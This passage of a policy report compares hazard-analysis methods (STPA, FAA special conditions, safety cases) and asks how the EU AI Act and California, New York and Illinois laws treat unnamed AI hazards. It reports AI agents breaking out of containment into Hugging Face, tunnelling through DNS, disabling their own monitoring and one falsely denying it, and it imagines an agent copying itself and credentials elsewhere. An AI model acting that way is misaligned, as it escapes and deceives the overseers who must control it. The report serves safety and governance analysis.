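Another limit, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), is that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist. A carmaker can find and fix 500 such scenarios without knowing whether those were most of them or very few.

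### Deriving hazards from control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram showing who controls what and the feedback each controller receives. Then they ask how each control action could cause a hazard, and finally why that might happen.

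Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. It pays invoices of up to £5,000 itself and asks a manager to approve larger ones. The bank makes the payments and sends confirmations to the agent, which writes a daily summary for the manager. The losses to prevent are the company paying money it doesn't owe and suppliers going unpaid.

| How control can go wrong | The agent orders a payment | The manager suspends the agent |
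|---|---|---|
| The action is missing | A valid invoice goes unpaid | The agent keeps paying forged invoices |
| The action itself does harm | The agent pays a forged invoice, or splits a large one to stay under the limit | Urgent payments stop for no good reason |
| The timing or order is wrong | Payment goes out before the goods arrive | The money has already left |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | Monthly payments continue after the contract ends | Suppliers go unpaid after the company has fixed the fault |

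The last step is to look for causes. Suppose the bank makes a payment but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent treats the payment as failed and sends it again. No part has broken, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts could miss this cause.

The manager might also fail to suspend the agent because the manager sees only a summary that the agent wrote. The summary could be wrong by accident, or the agent could be hiding something. In either case, the bank can fix the problem by sending its statements directly to the manager. STPA has led the analyst to deceptive behaviour without having a category for it, and the analyst didn't need to determine what the agent intended.

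Autonomous replication is easier to miss in this example because the diagram shows only one agent. If the agent copied itself and the bank password to another server, suspending the original would not stop the copy. The analyst would notice this only by asking who else could send orders to the bank.

Real systems also have connections that their owners don't expect. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they used an internal service for storing software packages to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A diagram that showed the service only as a source of software would not have shown those messages.

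STPA seems to find things that less structured methods overlook. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a scenario from a published sketch of an AI control safety case, and finds that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius recommends STPA as a check on existing methods such as model evaluations, and notes that frontier AI companies don't describe in detail any structured approach to finding hazards. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI called PHASE, and reports that it helps analysts detect sources of harm in both development and operation.

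Neither work tests whether the additional hazards would have led to real accidents. A method that makes analysts fill in every cell of a table will nearly always produce a longer list. A better comparison would give two equally experienced teams the same system and the same amount of time, have only one team use STPA, and later count the actual incidents each team had predicted.

### Requirements for one new design

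The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new aircraft model against general airworthiness rules. When those rules don't adequately cover a "novel or unusual design feature", it can write special conditions for that design alone. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set such conditions for the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. The general rules on batteries dated from 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 after a series of nickel-cadmium battery fires.

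Makers of phones and electric cars had already reported the dangers of lithium-ion batteries, so the FAA didn't have to predict them from scratch. The batteries are especially prone to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in heat and pressure, and some contain a flammable liquid. The agency published its proposal in April 2007 and put nine conditions into effect that November. One required a design that ruled out thermal runaway.

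The pilots' union wanted the FAA to require that the crew have a way to put out a battery fire. It later stressed that preventing a fire mattered most. The FAA replied that its conditions were meant to prevent fires, and it did not change them.

In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another overheated on a flight in Japan, and aviation authorities grounded the fleet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit in one cell that set off the others. Boeing had not designed the battery to contain the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA had not noticed this when it certified the aircraft.

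The problem here was that the FAA had accepted inadequate evidence that the design prevented thermal runaway, not that it was slow to absorb the hazard. The FAA had named thermal runaway more than five years before the fire.

Special conditions also leave the general rules unchanged. The US Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* contains another set, which the FAA wrote for non-rechargeable lithium batteries that Honeywell installs on Boeing 757s. A similar system for AI would need a regulator with the power to approve models, and developers who could say what was new about each one. Identifying what is new could be harder for AI than for batteries, because designers choose a battery's chemistry, while a model's new abilities may surprise even its developer.

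### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, so it can't excuse a hazard by pointing out that no rule mentions it. The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For instance, failed attempts to break out of the network might support the claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. Reviewers can then challenge each claim separately.

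*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes a complete safety case for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians in an emergency braking system. The system runs in a simulator and covers a deliberately narrow range of conditions. A safety case for a general-purpose AI model would have to cover far more uses.

The loss of the RAF Nimrod XV230 shows how badly a safety case can fail. The aircraft was lost on 2 September 2006 with all 14 people on board, after fuel probably leaked during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The case dates from 2005, according to the official terms of reference quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

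Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the government, called the safety case "lamentable" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found that it had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems had not finished dealing with about 40% of the hazards it listed. ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns against treating a clean history as proof of low risk, and here that assumption weakened the search for hazards.

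The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the review's principles for better safety cases, such as keeping them short, easy to understand and "home-grown". It also notes that the military had used safety cases only since 2002, while other dangerous industries had more experience with them. The Nimrod failure may therefore be better evidence about a new and careless programme than about safety cases in general.

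### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity.

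The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review should work:

- Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it, and the training team must respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
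- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now combines safety cases with its other safeguards. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

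These two documents explain what a safety case should contain and which safeguards OpenAI uses, but neither is a completed safety case for a named model. Outsiders can therefore judge the method but not the argument for a particular training run. The method behind the Nimrod safety case also looked respectable, and the problems were in the details of the case itself.

### Does a developer find only what it looks for?

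Each of these searches begins with somebody's description of the system. If a factory's chart leaves out a storage room, its HACCP plan will miss the bacteria growing there. A missing line in an STPA diagram or an unstated assumption in a safety case hides hazards in the same way. A developer under pressure to release a product also has a reason to leave the system's description incomplete.

Outside reviewers can question that description. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. They can publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest. But QinetiQ was also independent, so an outside adviser is no guarantee, especially if it sees only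 what the developer shows it.

Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom co-led its safety cases programme. They argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff need to work closely with outside experts without fear. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make colleagues more reluctant to write a blunt dissent report.

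Incident and near-miss reports can reveal hazards that nobody was looking for. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

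OpenAI now investigates every breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and any employee can propose that the company publish a case. This should reveal more near misses, but the company still has to notice them first. Anthropic's first search of its own test records, for example, missed one of its four break-ins.

Open-ended testing can find weaknesses before they cause an incident. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet or escape their containment. The models may try routes that no engineer would think of, so the search relies less on a diagram. But OpenAI still chooses their goal, and a model looking for a way out of a network won't necessarily reveal that another model is misreporting its work. A deceptive tester could also hide what it finds.

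Finding a hazard helps only if someone acts on the finding. Months before the July escape, two OpenAI employees warned executives that security around its models was inadequate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, blames its culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

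The leadership vetoes partly solve the problem, since one cautious executive can now stop a run. But these executives work for the company that wants to release the model. Coglianese and Lazer would see this as an implementation problem, which requires someone outside the firm who can penalise it for ignoring the hazards it finds. Experience with meat plants suggests that this person would also need enough expertise to tell a good plan from a bad one.

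## What do current AI laws require for a hazard they do not name?

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable AI models to look for serious risks of any kind, including ones no official has listed. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers choose their own methods, but cover only a few kinds of catastrophe. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The EU and California both required OpenAI to plan for such behaviour, but probably neither required it to report these cases.

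### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems with a particular use and for general-purpose models. Its heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that already need outside checks under EU law, such as medical devices. The others have a use that appears in an annex covering eight areas:

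- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and emergency care
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The European Commission can add a use to the annex without new legislation, but the use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The European Parliament or the member states can block the addition. The Commission reviews the list every year, but adding a ninth area requires a new law.

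This list contains uses, so it can't include behaviours such as deception or autonomous replication. A recruitment tool is high-risk whether or not it deceives anyone, and an agent that maintains a company's software is usually not high-risk, however it behaves. But if a system's use is on the list, its provider must identify all "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those the law doesn't name.

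These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

### An open definition for the most capable models

For general-purpose models, the Act uses the term "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

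- It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model.

This definition does not limit the cause of the harm. The Act presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models.

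The preamble to the EU AI Act gives examples of hazards, including models that copy themselves and problems of control when a model's aims differ from what people intended. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The EU published the Act in July 2024, 16 months after the first public test for autonomous replication.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or recall a model, even if nobody had named the risk before.

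The duty to report is narrower than the duty to assess risk. It covers only serious incidents, which are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer may therefore have to assess a hazard for years without having an incident to report.

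### How the Code of Practice looks for other risks

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how they can comply. Its chapter on safety names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists deception, self-replication and evasion of human oversight among the possible causes of loss of control. Deception entered the Code one year and eight months after the recognition date used above for deception of an overseer.

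Signatories must also follow a procedure for finding other risks:

1. The developer lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider research, monitoring of models in use, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk, using the three conditions in the Act's definition. It also considers how fast the harm could develop and whether anyone could reverse it.
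3. It looks for the source of the risk in the model's abilities, its tendencies, or the tools and access people give it.
4. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
5. It writes scenarios showing how each systemic risk could lead to harm.
6. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Where appropriate, this includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.
7. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If not, it must add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model.
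8. It explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office.

Step 4 matters most for an unnamed hazard. A developer that decides at this step that a risk isn't systemic doesn't have to write scenarios or run tests for it. The AI Office can question the decision, but its officials know less about the model than the developer does. Meat inspectors had the same difficulty with the plans that meat plants wrote.

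The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

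### What the three American laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same thresholds for New York.

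AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian text, defines catastrophic risk in two parts. The first is size. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is a closed list of what the model does in that incident:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
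- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical".

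A large developer in California must publish and follow a framework describing how it deals with catastrophic risk. The state does not prescribe thresholds or tests, but the framework must cover internal use of the company's models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". California thus made the previously voluntary frameworks mandatory, though companies still write their own.

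This arrangement gives companies some reason to promise little, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A promise can also be hard to enforce. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

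### Which incidents must developers report?

California requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or removal of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

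Only deception is reportable before it causes harm. It entered California law in September 2025, one year and ten months after the recognition date, and became reportable in January 2026. ISO took much longer to add a control for cloud services, as did NIST to add a family of controls for supply-chain attacks. The California law doesn't name self-replication. A model that copied itself to another company's server might be evading control, but the developer would not have to report it unless it caused enough harm or also involved deception.

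Earlier versions of California's AI safety bill were broader. One change made to address opponents' objections limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The law's whistleblower section kept a slightly wider definition, which covers theft of a model's weights even if it causes only property damage.

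These limits mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's list includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

New York also names deception of the developer, in almost the same words as California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions, with California allowing 15 days from discovery. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York's window is also 72 hours, according to Skadden's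 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Illinois also requires developers to have an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor might notice a hazard that the developer missed, but that depends on whether the audit covers more than compliance with the developer's own framework.

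### Who can update the definitions?

California requires an annual review of definitions, and the first report is due by 1 January 2027. But the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists only three terms for review: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These terms determine which companies the law covers. Nobody is required to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so a new hazard can be added to those definitions only if a legislator proposes an amendment.

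The other states have somewhat better arrangements for new hazards. New York gives rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could clarify what counts as deception, but its rules can't contradict the statute. Illinois's report on incidents must recommend updates to the Act (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). This is the clearest way to add a new hazard, but the recommendations will be based mainly on incidents that fit the existing definition.

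California can also cover an unnamed hazard indirectly. Its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. Developers can then choose to follow the federal text instead, and those that choose it but fail to comply break California law. If a federal agency wrote reporting standards around the broad "SI control incident" that NIST and its partners defined in October, California could adopt them without a vote in the legislature, but they would bind only the developers that chose them.

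### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent was repairing an internal testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching Slack, the company's chat application. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent took this as a reason to disable automatic alerts to the security team.

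Three days later OpenAI discovered a second case. An agent that was moving a program had removed its monitor to make the program match a reference version, and then falsely told the user that it had not. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

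Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too intent on finishing the job, but says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Under the EU Code, OpenAI had to foresee this kind of behaviour, because loss of control is one of the four named risks and covers both deception and evasion of oversight. It also had to keep the risk acceptable, which is a weaker duty than preventing every case. It probably didn't have to report either case as a serious incident, since there is no sign that anyone was harmed. But both look like near misses, which OpenAI must consider when it next identifies risks. If they undermine its reasons for thinking the model acceptable, it must also update its report to the AI Office.

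California required OpenAI to describe in its framework how it manages models that get around oversight during internal use. Whether OpenAI had to report the two cases depends on the four conditions in the clause about deception.

| Condition | GPT-6.1 Sol agent | GPT-6 Astra agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | No reported lie | Yes, in its answer to the user |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | No, it disabled the alerts without deceiving anyone | Unclear, because it removed the monitor first and lied afterwards |
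| This happened outside a test meant to provoke it | Yes | Yes |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful |

A prosecutor could argue that the false denial helped to keep the monitor off, which would meet the second condition. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because one agent removing one monitor from an internal program is far from causing 50 casualties. But a model that will do this in routine work might also do it where the stakes are higher, and several similar cases make that more plausible. Lawyers could reasonably disagree, but a company that wants to avoid reporting has a good argument.

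OpenAI published its account in a blog post on 20 October, 14 days after discovering the second case. That was within California's 15-day limit, but a blog post does not count as a report to the state. California keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. The public learned of the cases because OpenAI voluntarily discloses some misbehaviour under a policy it announced that September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

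California had no specific rule against the behaviour itself. OpenAI would have broken the law only if it had failed to follow its own framework, missed a required report or misled the public about its safeguards.

The laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. If the same thing happened in January 2027, New York's wording would raise the same doubts, and OpenAI would have only 72 hours to settle them. Illinois's law may be stricter, since MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists "any incident signaling a materially increased catastrophic risk" as a reportable event, with no mention of deception. If that summary is exact, the first agent's conduct would be as reportable as the second's, provided the state accepted that the risk had increased.

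### A behaviour that no text names

The monitoring cases were fairly easy to foresee because lawmakers had already written about deception and oversight. Suppose instead that agents built on one advanced model order medicines for several hundred hospitals. Each agent learns to prefer the suppliers the other agents use, because those suppliers deliver fastest. No agent lies or exceeds its permissions, and hospital staff approve every order. Within a year, almost all the hospitals depend on one factory. A fire then closes it, and 60 patients die for lack of a drug.

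| | Did the developer have to look for it? | Did it have to report the deaths? | Did it have to prevent them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the risk is systemic | Yes, if the model contributed to them | Only by keeping a systemic risk acceptable |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Probably not | No |

The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordering hospital supplies. The Commission might be able to add it under critical infrastructure, but the addition would apply only from then on.

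A developer following the Code's procedure could catch the problem earlier if, while looking for risks to public health, it asked what would happen if thousands of agents made the same choice. But it could also decide that the risk isn't systemic and stop at step 4. Simple ordering software might all choose the same supplier too, so the danger may not be "specific" to the capabilities of advanced models. After the deaths, the developer would have to report a serious incident once it had established that the model was linked to them, or that a link was reasonably likely.

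Sixty deaths are enough to meet the size test in the American state laws, but they don't count as harm from a catastrophic risk because the model did none of the things the laws list. It gave no help with weapons, committed no crime, and would have stopped if anyone had told it to. The Californian law doesn't define "loss of control", so a state official could try to stretch the term to cover this case, but that would be harder to argue because staff had approved every order.

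The state laws give developers latitude in how they manage a listed danger, but cover only the dangers they list. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the reverse approach, with a general ban that covers any toxic chemical and lists that guide inspections.

### The case for starting with principles

Jonas Schuett and co-authors argue in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that frontier AI regulation should begin with broad principles and gradually shift to specific rules as regulators learn which practices work. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test for certain dangerous abilities using a set protocol. The paper recommends that governments have regulators closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and urgently build the expertise to do this.

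Their argument depends on three premises: that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices. The monitoring cases support the first premise, since OpenAI itself could not explain what its agents had done. The third is weaker because developers, though they know their models best, also profit from releasing them.

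Kaplow's reasoning about costs also supports using a broad test. Very few companies train frontier models, so applying the test to each company costs little compared with writing good rules for a technology that keeps changing. A regulator could review every company's plan in detail, as the TSA does for about one hundred pipeline operators.

California's legislature had earlier passed a broader bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. It listed several and added "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which might have covered the hospital deaths. The bill would also have required reports when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of such harm, even if it deceived nobody.

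### Objections from both sides

Companies objected to SB 1047 partly because they could not know what "reasonable care" would require. American employers make the same complaint about heat. A developer that could be sued over a hazard nobody had described may hold back useful products, or spend money on documents meant mainly to help its defense in court. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding this kind of breadth.

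But narrow rules also have drawbacks for companies. Reason Foundation worries that the fixed computing threshold will miss powerful models as training becomes more efficient, while still catching older and weaker ones. It also fears that reporting could become a formality. Views within industry also differ. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

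Safety advocates object instead that principles let companies judge themselves. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds, and a company under commercial pressure may set them where its next model will pass. HHS had a similar problem with its flexible rule on health records. These advocates want specific duties that an outsider can check, such as a ban on agents that can switch off their own monitors. That rule would be easy to write now, but it would have been harder to think of in 2025, and it would not help with the hospital orders.

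Advocates also want broader coverage. Wiener now says the state should have adopted the original bill, according to Pho. The two demands are compatible, because a law can combine a general duty for unlisted hazards with specific rules for hazards regulators already understand.

Supporters of SB 53 defend it as a way of finding out which rules to write. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. California trusts developers to manage the risks but requires them to disclose evidence so that the state can verify their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that this can't be the final policy, and want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

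The approach is currently weakest at getting near misses reported. Regulators need near misses to learn what the next rule should be, but three of the four kinds of incident in California's law exclude them. The state had no right to a report on the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps none on the disabled monitors, although both were the kind of evidence the law was meant to produce.
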